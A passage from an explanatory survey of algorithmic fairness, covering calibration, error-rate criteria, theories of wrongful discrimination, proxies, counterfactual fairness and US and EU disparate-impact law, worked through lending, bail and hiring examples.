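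*Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) shows that when predictions are uncertain, groups with lower average outcomes often end up with lower true and false positive rates, even if the model ignores group membership. In the lending example from the previous section, the good borrowers in group B lose out in this way.

Equalising the rates doesn't necessarily help them much. The equalized-odds rule in that example raises their approval rate by only about six percentage points, and closes most of the gap by refusing good borrowers in A. Better information about applicants in B would address Grant's complaint more directly.

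### The same mistake, for bail and for a support service

Hedden considers the objection that the coin predictor is fair only because its predictions have no consequences for anyone. He replies that anyone who says this concedes his point, since they accept that the predictor is fair even though it violates the criteria. He adds that a belief may wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. In 1995, the black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a Washington club when a woman took him for a member of staff and asked him to fetch her coat. Some philosophers think her assumption wronged him, apart from the request. Hedden also says that one could attach payoffs to the coin predictions and still treat nobody differently because of their room.

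Whether a mistake burdens or benefits someone depends on what people do with the prediction. Suppose a court jails every defendant with a medium or high COMPAS score until trial. By ProPublica's figures, black defendants would then bear the burden of a false positive almost twice as often as white defendants.

Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, proposes responding to risk with support. Suppose the court uses the same scores to offer voluntary job training or help with housing. A false positive is then a defendant who gets help he didn't need. The people with most reason to complain are those who got no offer and were later arrested again. White defendants who were arrested again would have been more likely than black ones to miss out, so the same scores would now put white defendants at a disadvantage. If the programme were compulsory, with jail for missed appointments, a false positive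 would be a burden again.

Hedden sees this as one more reason to reject the criteria, because if the harm depends on how an algorithm is used, violating a criterion doesn't always harm a group. Others conclude that an algorithm's fairness can't be separated from its likely use. The example doesn't show which view is right, because fairness could require equal false positive rates when an algorithm is used to decide who goes to jail but not when it is used to decide who gets job training.

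According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Long thinks that a fair decision maker gives equal weight to the risks and harms of error for each group. If those harms differ between groups, the cutoffs should differ too. Let D be the harm of jailing someone who would not reoffend and R the harm of releasing someone who would. By the same reasoning that set the lender's threshold, the court should jail people whose risk of reoffending is above D/(D + R).

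If wrongly jailing a defendant does as much harm as wrongly releasing one, that cutoff is 50%. If poorer defendants suffer twice as much from jail, because they lose jobs and homes, their cutoff rises to 67%. A poor defendant with a 60% risk is then released, while a rich one with the same risk stays in jail. The court has counted everyone's losses on the same scale, though some people will call this a double standard. The scores stay as calibrated as before, and the error rates may move closer together or further apart.

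Lazar and Stone agree with Hedden that predictions should be judged apart from decisions, but they disagree with him about what makes a prediction just. A court that uses a prediction to justify a decision would be arguing in a circle if it had already used that decision to judge the prediction. They also worry that engineers who adjust models to bring about their own idea of a just society will bypass the democratic process. They recommend testing a model at a range of reasonable cutoffs and leaving the final choice to people with the authority to make it.

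Hedden compares the choice of whether to change a fair algorithm to congestion pricing, which may hit poor drivers hardest. A city doesn't have to scrap the charge or exempt poor drivers if the government can cut their income tax instead. He concedes that such remedies may be politically impossible, or unavailable to a company that only sells software. He thinks that in some of those cases there is good reason to change or abandon an algorithm even if it is fair.

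### Does calibration survive?

The coin case shows only that a fair predictor can satisfy calibration, so it gives no reason to think that fairness requires calibration. Hedden finds calibration intuitively compelling because, without it, the same score would be evidence of different risks in different groups. Hellman likewise says in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that equal predictive accuracy makes a score mean the same thing for each group.

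Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups. She imagines an algorithm that gives a score of 8, meaning an 80% risk, to people in eight groups of equal size. These are the shares who actually have the outcome:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
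| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The algorithm is calibrated by race and by age, because the average is 80% for black people, white people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds. It is not calibrated by sex, because the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is white, 20 and female. Her score of 8 could mean 80%, 67.5% or, taking all three traits together, 70%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and someone has to decide which frequency applies to her.

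Engineers can calibrate a predictor for more and more groups, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all of them, because the people an imperfect one gets wrong form a group for which it is miscalibrated. Hu adds that anyone who knew the right reference class for each person could look up the probability directly and wouldn't need calibration as a safeguard.

This undermines the idea that calibration guarantees Emily fair treatment as an individual, but miscalibration by race can still be harmful. A judge who learned that a score of 8 meant 90% for one race and 60% for another would have good reason to distrust the score. Hu also leaves room for other defences of calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that fairness requires calibration at all, because people don't think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring entails unfair bias.

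Calibration is not sufficient for fairness. Suppose the lender scores group A as before but gives everyone in group B a score of 32%, which is B's base rate. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but nobody in B gets a loan.

Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. In another of Hedden's cases, the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. The only way to give calibrated scores is to base them on the room. If fairness can't require both calibration and ignoring group membership, Hedden is inclined to drop the second requirement.

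### Base rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva argues that fairness does not require calibration, even for socially important groups. In his example, an algorithm assigns an accident risk of 5% to drivers with good credit and 10% to drivers with bad credit. The true risks are 2.5% and 5% for old drivers, and 3.75% for all young drivers. Relative to their true risk, old drivers are scored more harshly than young drivers if their credit is good and more leniently if it is bad. Eva considers the algorithm fair to both age groups because these two effects cancel out. Hu answers that credit is unrelated to accidents among young drivers, so it is unfair to separate them by it. Those with bad credit get twice the score of other young drivers despite having the same risk, and it does not help them that the effects cancel out across their age group.

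Eva's alternative, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The lending example satisfies it, since both differences are 24 percentage points. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva connects base rate tracking closely with Dwork and colleagues' condition that similar people should get similar outcomes.

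Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that calibration implies base rate tracking, so the coin case cannot refute base rate tracking. But base rate tracking does not imply calibration. If calibrated scores of 80% and 20% each rose by 10 points, they would no longer be calibrated, but the difference between the groups' averages would stay the same.

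Even this weaker criterion conflicts with balanced errors. As in the previous section, let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of those who would not repay and y the average score of those who would. The group's average score exceeds its base rate by

x − p(1 − y + x).

If x and y are the same in both groups, these amounts match only when the base rates are equal or when 1 − y + x = 0, which means perfect prediction.

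Base rate tracking also rests on the debatable intuition that it is unfair to treat a riskier group as no riskier than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers airport security as a counterexample, since many people think it fairest to screen everyone's bags even though passengers pose different risks.

### Requirement or evidence

A criterion can be evidence of unfairness even if fairness doesn't require meeting it. Hellman looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because a court that accepts more of one mistake to avoid the other is making a moral judgement about how bad each mistake is. It would be unfair to make that judgement differently for black and white defendants. But the ratio also depends on base rates, so she treats a difference between groups as a sign of unfairness, not as unfairness itself. The philosophers Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King,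 who think fairness requires caring equally about each group, also treat such a difference as prima facie evidence of unfairness.

The lending example shows why they are cautious. The lender wrongly approves 120 people and wrongly refuses 80 in group A, but wrongly approves 40 and wrongly refuses 160 in group B. The ratio of wrongful approvals to wrongful refusals is therefore 1.5 in A and 0.25 in B, even though the lender applies the same cutoff to calibrated scores in both groups.

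The philosopher Fabian Beigang would compare only people who match in every respect except group membership. If income alone determines the lender's scores, this means pairing 200 of A's high scorers with B's 200, and A's 400 low scorers with 400 of B's. In each matched group of 600, the true positive rate is 67%, the false positive rate is 11% and 80% of approvals are correct, so equalized odds and predictive parity both hold. This is good evidence that the lender treats people with the same income alike. But the comparison leaves out 400 high scorers from A and 400 low scorers from B, whose different incomes produced the disparity. Some philosophers also deny that one can hold income fixed and vary only race, because they regard economic disadvantage as part of what race is in an unequal society.

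Hedden is closer to these views than his conclusion suggests. He accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence that an algorithm relies on group membership or a proxy for it. The strength of this evidence depends on the base rates and on how many clear and borderline cases each group contains. Hu finds general agreement that no proposed criterion is sufficient for fairness. Lazar and Stone also think the seriousness of a gap depends on its cause. On any of these views, if a lender approves good borrowers far more often in one group than in another, someone should investigate the cause.

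## What makes discrimination wrong, and can a model discriminate?

An investigation like that may find no prejudice and no errors in the data. Suppose a software company trains a hiring model on accurate records of its past engineers' performance. The model does not use sex as an input. It scores applicants with at least five years' programming experience at 70% and everyone else at 40%, and the company interviews those who score 70%. A thousand men and a thousand women apply.

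| Group | Experience | Applicants | Would do well | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Five years or more | 600 | 420 | Interview |
| Men | Less | 400 | 160 | Reject |
| Women | Five years or more | 300 | 210 | Interview |
| Women | Less | 700 | 280 | Reject |

The scores are equally accurate for men and women. But the company interviews 60% of the men and 30% of the women, and rejects 280 women who would have done well. Women in this example have less experience because some had teachers who steered them away from computing, some lost earlier jobs to sexist employers, and some stopped work to look after children.

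Whether the company has wronged these women depends on what makes discrimination wrong. Philosophers have given several answers, most of them with human decision makers in mind.

### Ill will

According to what Binns calls mental state accounts, discrimination is wrong because the decision maker dislikes one group or prefers another. A formula that counts years of experience has no such attitudes. Binns concludes that if these accounts are right, algorithmic decisions are not usually wrongful discrimination, though they may be wrong for other reasons.

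The people behind a model do have attitudes. A programmer could choose features to keep women out, or carelessly overlook an obvious gap. A model can also learn from thousands of prejudiced human judgements, and some philosophers hold groups responsible for the judgements their members make collectively. The software company has done none of this. Its managers would be at fault if they did nothing after seeing the table but would have acted at once had men been losing out. A second company might use the same model and interview the same people, but only after its managers had looked hard for a fairer rule and found none. It would have done nothing wrong on these accounts, although the rejected women may not see much difference between the two companies.

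### Judging people by their group

Statistical discrimination means judging people by generalisations about a group they belong to. Many people think it is wrong, even when the generalisation is true, because it fails to treat people as individuals. For example, a woman who would have been a good engineer can complain that a company judged her by how other people with short careers had performed. Binns gives the example of harsher border checks for travellers from Muslim-majority countries. If failing to treat people as individuals is what makes discrimination wrong, every predictive model discriminates by design, because it gives the same score to any two people with the same recorded attributes.

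The legal scholar Frederick Schauer replies that every test generalises. The company could replace its experience rule with a programming test, but it would then be generalising from test scores to performance at work. Unless the test were perfect, some people who did badly on it would have made good engineers. The 160 good male engineers whom the company rejected could also make the same complaint, so it doesn't explain why discrimination by sex is especially bad.

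Binns suggests that the real objection may be to generalisations that are less precise than they could be. On this view, the strength of the objection depends on how many people a rule misjudges, who they are, and what a better rule would cost. If a programming test costs $50 per person, the company could test all 1,100 low scorers for $55,000 and find many of the 440 good engineers among them. It would therefore have a weaker excuse for rejecting low scorers untested than a company with no better test available.

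In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson holds that discrimination is wrong when it disrespects someone's standing as a person, either by giving her interests too little weight or by ignoring that she is an autonomous agent who shapes her own life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a decision maker may use generalisations about race or sex but must also consider how a person's own choices set her apart from the group.

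A company that deducted points from every woman and ignored what each had done would clearly fail this test. The experience rule does better, since a career is partly a person's own work. But it treats a woman who chose to start late the same as one whom employers kept rejecting, and it ignores what either woman taught herself. A model cannot respect or disrespect anyone, but on Eidelson's account it doesn't need to, because the company chooses what evidence to collect and how to weigh it.

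### Insult and harm

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. To demean people is to treat them as having lower moral worth while having enough power to put them down. Whether an act is demeaning depends on its meaning in its social setting, so it can demean people even if nobody intends it or feels hurt.

A model's output can be demeaning in this sense. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, found that typing a black-sounding first name into a search engine brought up something about an arrest record 25% more often than a white-sounding one did. The hiring model is a less obvious case. Employers ask everyone for experience, and a rejection for lack of it carries the same message for a woman as for a man. Deducting points for having attended a women's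 college would be easier to call demeaning. But the account has trouble with scores that nobody outside the company sees, because the women lose the same interviews whether or not the scores carry a message.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) instead explains the wrong by the harm discrimination does, giving more weight to harm to people who are already badly off. A model can cause harm without having a mind, but whether it harms the women depends on what it is compared with. If the company chose its 900 interviewees by lottery, about 450 would be women, so women get about 150 fewer interviews with the model. If a panel of sexist managers would otherwise have interviewed 200 women, women get 100 more with the model.

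The number of companies using the same model matters too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary mistake by one lender is not in itself of moral concern, but can become so when every lender uses the same tool and the applicant can't borrow anywhere. Similarly, a widely sold hiring model can keep a woman out of a whole occupation, not just out of one firm as a sexist manager can.

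In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) looks at harm to society as well as to the rejected applicants. He argues that inequality does extra damage when it follows visible traits such as race or sex. Employers learn to treat the trait as a clue to skill. Members of the group expect this and have less reason to acquire the skill, which confirms the employers' belief. When the group also lives apart, each person's bad luck reduces the contacts and opportunities of the others. Stigma then makes outsiders less sympathetic to the group. The argument about separation is stronger for race than for sex, since men and women mostly live in the same neighbourhoods and often in the same homes.

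Eidelson's objection would apply even to an omniscient employer who selected exactly the applicants who would do best, if those applicants were disproportionately white and male. So even a perfectly accurate hiring model could be objectionable, and the company would have a reason to depart from its predictions.

### Compounding injustice

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) also considers how people came to have the traits that a model measures. She argues that if an action will compound a past injustice, that is a reason against doing it. She distinguishes two ways in which injustice gets into data. Sexist managers who underrate women make the records inaccurate, and better records would help. An unjustly underfunded school leaves its pupils with fewer skills, and even accurate records of those skills will reflect the injustice. The hiring company's data reflect injustice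 in this second way.

An actor compounds an injustice only if it takes the injustice or its immediate effects as a reason for doing something that makes the victim worse off. In one of Hellman's examples, a life insurer charges Amy more because her partner abused her, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year. The price accurately reflects her risk, but it adds a financial cost to the harm her abuser has already done. In another, an employer turns down Aliyah because she lacks skills that her underfunded school failed to teach. The employer didn't cause her lack of skills, but it chose to hire by those skills, and Hellman thinks this makes it partly responsible for deepening the injustice.

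The same reasoning applies to a woman who has little experience because earlier employers rejected her for being a woman. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017), Hellman had already found the idea in a 1969 case. An American court prohibited a seniority system that effectively kept black workers out of better-paid jobs in their company. Seniority, like experience, was a neutral measure that reflected the effects of earlier exclusion.

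This account applies easily to algorithms because a company can act on a trait that injustice produced whether or not its model has intentions. The company then has a reason to act differently, but other reasons can outweigh it. A hospital should not appoint an incompetent surgeon, even if she is incompetent because her medical school was unjustly underfunded. Finding new features does not necessarily help either. In a third example, Darnell earns less because of racial discrimination by employers, and a lender replaces income with credit history, health and marital status. Hellman warns that this may compound the same injustice. A low income can damage a person's credit and health.

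Eidelson thinks his objection is more plausible as moral theory and better explains the purpose of anti-discrimination norms. The two views have different implications in the hiring case. Hellman's principle gives the company a reason to favour women whom sexist employers rejected and a man from an underfunded school, but not a woman who spent five years travelling. The company would struggle to tell from its records which applicant was which. Eidelson's argument gives the company as much reason to favour the traveller as the other women, because hiring any of them weakens the pattern, but it may give no reason to favour the man. Hellman's view better explains why a particular person has a complaint, but a company could act on Eidelson's more easily.

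### When a neutral trait counts as a proxy

The company might answer that it can't be treating anyone worse because of her sex, since its model has no information about sex. That depends on whether the model uses a proxy for sex, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about what makes a neutral trait a proxy for a protected characteristic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests the rival accounts on two examples. In one, loosely based on a real case, an algorithm learns that graduates of Wellesley, Smith and other women's colleges have not succeeded as software engineers, and gives applicants from those colleges lower scores. In the other, a lender's model learns that people in certain postcodes are less likely to repay, and because of segregation many of those people are black.

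On the simplest account, a trait is a proxy if it is strongly correlated with the protected characteristic. Graduates of women's colleges are nearly all women, so attending one seems a perfect proxy, but if only 20 of the 1,000 women who apply did so, a rule based on that trait doesn't affect the other 980. The United States Supreme Court faced a similar mismatch in 1979, when almost all veterans were men. It declined to treat a hiring preference for veterans as a proxy for sex, partly because the non-veterans included both men and women. Someone who defines proxies by correlation must decide which overlap matters and how large it has to be. Under such a definition, postcodes might count as a proxy only in highly segregated cities.

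A second account, based on information value, counts a trait as a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with the protected characteristic. Suppose graduates of women's colleges do exactly as well as other women. Attendance at a women's college then improves a model's predictions only if the model has no data on applicants' sex. Attendance is therefore a proxy, even if few women went to such colleges. This account is attractive because a ban on using sex would achieve little if companies could use traits that matter only as clues to sex.

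Postcodes fail this test, since they also reflect wealth and income and would still help to predict repayment if the lender knew everyone's race. This is a problem for anyone who treats postcodes as the standard example of a proxy. A trait that got 95% of its predictive power from race and 5% from something else would also fail the test. One could repair the account by making proxy status a matter of degree, so that a trait is more of a proxy the more predictive power it loses once race is known. In the hiring example, experience loses none of its predictive power once sex is known, because it raises the chance of doing well from 40% to 70% among both men and women.

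On a third account, a trait is a proxy if past injustice explains why it picks out the people it does. Postcodes qualify, because housing discrimination helped to create segregated neighbourhoods. The women's colleges arguably qualify too, because many opened when leading colleges admitted only men, although their students today could go elsewhere. Programming experience qualifies to the extent that women have less of it because of sexist employers and teachers.

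This account fits the postcode case best, but it is broad. It would often count income as a proxy for race and sex, and a lender can hardly ignore income. Under this account, the ban on proxies also closely resembles Hellman's principle against compounding injustice, except that her principle gives a reason that other reasons can outweigh, whereas people usually treat a ban on using race as close to absolute.

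Some people instead define a proxy by intention, so a postcode is a proxy for race when somebody uses it to exclude black applicants. This definition covers a lender who deliberately discriminates through seemingly neutral criteria, but not an algorithm that learns to use the same postcodes without anyone intending to exclude black applicants.

### Counterfactual fairness

Computer scientists have also tried to define directly what it means for a protected characteristic to make no difference to a prediction. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Working this out requires a causal model, a set of equations stating what affects what. Their simplest example is a car insurer that wants to predict accidents, with this diagram:

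race → red car ← aggressive driving → accidents

Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge members of this group, even though it never looks at race.

Write A for the protected characteristic, X for the other recorded facts, U for background factors that nobody has recorded, and Ŷ for the prediction. The prediction is counterfactually fair if

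P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other group a′. The left side is the chance of prediction y for someone with features x who belongs to group a. The right side is that chance for the same person after the causal model has switched the group to a′ and changed everything that depends on it.

Suppose that the redness of a person's car, on some scale, equals their aggressiveness, plus 2 for members of one racial group. To calculate what a member whose car has a redness of 5 would have paid for insurance in the other group, the insurer first infers the background factors, here his aggressiveness of 3. It then switches his group in the equations. Finally, it works out that his car's redness would have been 3 and his aggressiveness unchanged. If the insurer charges $100 per point of redness, he pays $500 but would have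 paid $300 in the other group, which is unfair. If it charges $100 per point of aggressiveness, he pays $300 either way. The insurer needs to know his race to work out his aggressiveness from his car's redness, so leaving race out of the data can create unfairness where there was none.

In general, a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only things that the protected characteristic doesn't affect. Kusner and colleagues tried this with data on 21,790 American law students. They assumed that race and sex influence entrance-test scores and grades, and estimated what was left after removing that influence. A standard model that predicted first-year grades from everything, including race and sex, had a typical error of 0.873. Leaving out race and sex raised it to 0.894. Two counterfactually fair versions were slightly less accurate, with errors of 0.918 and 0.929.

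The researchers tested the standard models for unfairness by changing students' race and sex in their own causal model. The standard models' predictions shifted when race changed but hardly moved when sex changed, because the causal model contained only a weak link from sex to grades and test scores. This result depends on the causal model being right, and the researchers acknowledge that data can't generally confirm a causal model's equations, since infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations.

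The hiring model is harder than the red car, because experience really does improve performance:

sex → experience → performance ← ability

If a rejected woman had been a man, she might well have had five years' experience and an interview, so the model is not counterfactually fair. A fair model would have to rely on ability, or give her credit for the experience she would have had as a man. Kusner and colleagues accept this kind of consequence. They conclude that even a perfect prediction of loan default would be unfair if people default because prejudiced employers wouldn't hire them. But the woman would still start work with less experience, and the company might have to train her.

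If ability has the same distribution among men and women, so does any score that uses only ability, and the company will interview both sexes at the same rate. This is statistical parity, the criterion that rules out perfect prediction when base rates differ. The title of another paper, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022), makes the same point ("demographic parity" is another name for statistical parity). Kusner and colleagues mention variants that treat only some causal paths as unfair, which would let the company count experience. But somebody must then decide which paths are fair, and people who disagree about counting experience will disagree about that too.

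People also mean different things when they imagine someone having been of another sex. As *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out, one must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. If an applicant had ticked a different box for sex on the form last week, the hiring model would have given her the same score, so it trivially passes a test based on that change. If she had been born male, her schooling and career might have been different, and her score might have changed as a result, in which case the model fails the test.

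### Can sex change while all else stays fixed?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the causal diagrams themselves. An analyst who uses such a diagram assumes modularity, which means that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that can be changed without affecting the others. The analyst can then remove the arrow from sex to experience, for example, and assume that "sex" still means the same thing.

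A famous study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s found that the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments. It arose overall because women had applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, draws a diagram in which sex affects admission both directly and through the department applied to. He treats only the direct effect as intentional discrimination. To measure it, one imagines changing applicants' sex while holding their departments fixed.

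Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the pattern of who applies where is part of what sex is as a social category. They compare it to Catholicism, where attending Sunday Mass and believing in the Resurrection are part of what being Catholic is, rather than effects of a separate trait. A diagram in which every Catholic switched to Saturday services at a temple while "Catholic" kept its meaning would make no sense. Likewise, they write, "math is a male-y thing". Some women are mathematicians, just as some Catholics skip Mass, but these individuals do not change what the category means in society.

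They also use an example about earlobes to argue that discrimination is wrong because of these social meanings. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This may be irrational or unkind, but it isn't the kind of wrong people worry about in sex discrimination, because nothing else in anyone's life depends on earlobes. If society began steering people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would be more serious. So an analyst who tries to isolate pure sex discrimination by removing the "indirect effects" of sex also removes what makes it discrimination.

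If this is right, a hiring model that rewards programming experience may be acting on sex even if its data has no column for sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not conclude that every such model is wrongful, because that would also require a moral theory. This qualification matters because men and women differ on average in so many ways that few hiring criteria would be unconnected with sex, and the company still needs to know which criteria to drop.

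### Manipulating signals

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger defends causal tests against an earlier version of the objection, which Kohler-Hausmann made in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2018). Kohler-Hausmann imagined a society in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. An anthropologist who studied only the effect of the capes would misunderstand the custom, because people give way to the Royals' status, not their clothing.

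Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, agrees that a cape experiment wouldn't explain Royal status. But if people step aside for a commoner wearing a cape, the experiment shows that they treat Royals and commoners differently. The experimenter leaves the person's category unchanged, but changes a signal of it to what it would have been had the person belonged to another category, and looks for a change in the outcome. Weinberger compares this with relabelling a genuine painting as a forgery to see how much buyers would offer. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, and the value of authenticity is a social convention, but authenticity still affects prices.

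In a well-known study of employers, researchers sent out résumés with randomly assigned black-sounding or white-sounding names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Hiring software is easier to test, because researchers can submit the same application thousands of times and change one line. If the score falls when they replace a mixed college with a similar women's college, the model is responding to a signal of sex.

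Weinberger admits that some cases have too many signals to separate. Academics restaged the first presidential debate of 2016 with a male actor repeating Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a female actor repeating Donald Trump's. Many in the audience reacted worse to the male "Clinton" than they had to the original, and wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't show that voters had ignored Clinton's gender, because a smile means something different on a man. Changing everything that people interpret through gender would leave very little of Clinton to test. Weinberger still thinks that giving up on causal tests altogether would be crippling, because the law has to distinguish an employer who rejects someone for her race from one who simply dislikes her.

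His method handles the women's college well, but not the software company's use of experience. In his hiring example, he holds qualifications fixed, and he acknowledges that this assumes an employer may consider them without discriminating. The software company passes his test only if it was entitled to use experience, and Hellman and Eidelson give reasons to doubt that it was.

### Choosing the comparison

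More recent work tries to reconcile causal tests with the idea that race and sex are social categories. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) compare race to a colour. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one because it is red. Nobody can make an object red without making it crimson, scarlet or some other shade, yet redness still causes the pecking. Similarly, nobody can change a person's race without changing some of the features that constitute it, but race can still be a cause. Researchers must state which features they count as part of race, and others can then challenge the list.

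Leavitt (2026) goes further in *Which Effect of Race?* and denies that a causal comparison must hold everything else equal. Suppose a prosecutor reads arrest files and decides whom to charge. A researcher can compare the prosecutor's response to a black and a white suspect who were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely black part of New York. Or she can compare a black suspect arrested in Brownsville with a white one arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side, because race and neighbourhood are usually correlated in this way. A white suspect in Brownsville is unusual but still white, since a person's racial category depends on actual or presumed descent. Both comparisons are therefore well defined, and a randomised experiment can measure either.

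Holding other traits equal can change whether a study finds discrimination. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning and asked whether Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates. He found no such preference when everything else was held equal, but he did find one when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity as they do in society.

The same happens in the hiring example. Among applicants with equal experience, men and women get identical scores. When experience varies as it does among the real applicants, men score 58% on average and women 49%. Both results are correct. In *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that researchers can test for discrimination, but argue that every test depends on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment. Someone who thinks discrimination is wrong because of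 the ill will behind it has reason to look at the comparison that holds experience equal. Someone who objects to compounding injustice or to patterned inequality will want an explanation of the nine-point gap.

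## Discrimination law and the dispute over unequal outcomes

Since 1971, American employers have sometimes had to explain unequal outcomes in court. That year, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the Supreme Court considered a company that required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test to get certain jobs. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both kept out more black workers than white ones. Lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate, but the justices ruled against it. They concluded that Congress meant Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, to cover the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. Congress added this kind of liability, called disparate impact, to the text of Title VII in 1991.

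### How a court tests a disparity

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch from within the Justice Department, describes the procedure in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). A claim that reaches trial has three steps:

1. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
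2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

The software company from the previous section interviews 60% of men and 30% of women because its model rewards five years' experience. At the first step, the women can point to the model as the cause of this gap. At the second, the company can answer that experienced applicants are much more likely to do well in the job. Barocas and Selbst pointed out in 2014 that machine learning models would pass this step easily, because they are designed to find whatever predicts the target. At the third step, the women could propose the programming test for low scorers, and the court would have to decide whether a test that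 costs $55,000 is "equally effective".

The first step can be harder with software than with a diploma requirement, because an applicant can't see which of several hundred features counted against her. Title VII partly allows for this. It lets a court treat the whole decision process as one practice if a worker shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

### The four-fifths rule

Title VII doesn't specify how large a disparity has to be. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, and three other federal bodies adopted a rule of thumb in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies will generally regard the difference as evidence of adverse impact.

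The ratio is 30/60 = 0.5 for the software company and 20/60 = 0.33 for the lending example. The lending ratio only illustrates the calculation, because the rule was written for employment and other statutes cover credit.

The ratio measures how far decisions are from statistical parity, regardless of who would have repaid or done well. Even if the lender predicted repayment perfectly, its ratio would be only 32/56 = 0.57. The equalized-odds rule from the same example gives 0.77. Both ratios are too low to pass, so a low ratio can't by itself show that a decision maker has judged anyone wrongly.

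A high ratio can also hide a large difference in rejection rates. If a firm accepts 96% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.94, but the firm rejects women two and a half times as often as men. In small firms, a single hire can change the ratio sharply. If an employer hires two of four men and one of four women, the ratio is 0.5, and hiring one more woman would raise it to 1. The Guidelines therefore allow a smaller gap to count against an employer when it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one not to count when the numbers are small. The ratio bears only on the first of the three steps, so an employer who fails that step can still justify the practice.

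### Measuring a disparity and correcting it

An employer can compare selection rates by race or sex without treating anyone differently, but legal trouble starts when it uses group data to change decisions. The equal-approval rule in the lending example refuses 200 high scorers in group A and approves 200 low scorers in group B. Each of the 200 people refused could say that the lender would have approved him with the same score if he had belonged to group B. That is very close to the definition of disparate treatment. Congress prohibited this remedy in employment in 1991, when it banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex.

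The best-known conflict between the two prohibitions is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters an exam for promotion, and white candidates did better than others. Fearing a disparate-impact suit, the city threw out the results. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was racial discrimination, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose such a suit. But the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

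Suppose the software company trains two models that predict performance equally well and, before scoring any applicants, picks the one with the smaller gap between men and women. Any man and woman with the same record still get the same score. Under *Ricci* this looks like permissible test design. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if an employer adopts it to alter the racial balance, and it cites a court that extended the logic of *Ricci* to sex. If that view is right, the company may introduce the programming test to find good engineers but not to find women, even if the test and its results are the same in both cases.

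### European courts and the AI Act

European Union law prohibits indirect discrimination in similar terms. A neutral rule must not put a protected group at a particular disadvantage unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. But EU law has no four-fifths rule, and judges have differed on how much disadvantage is enough to require justification.

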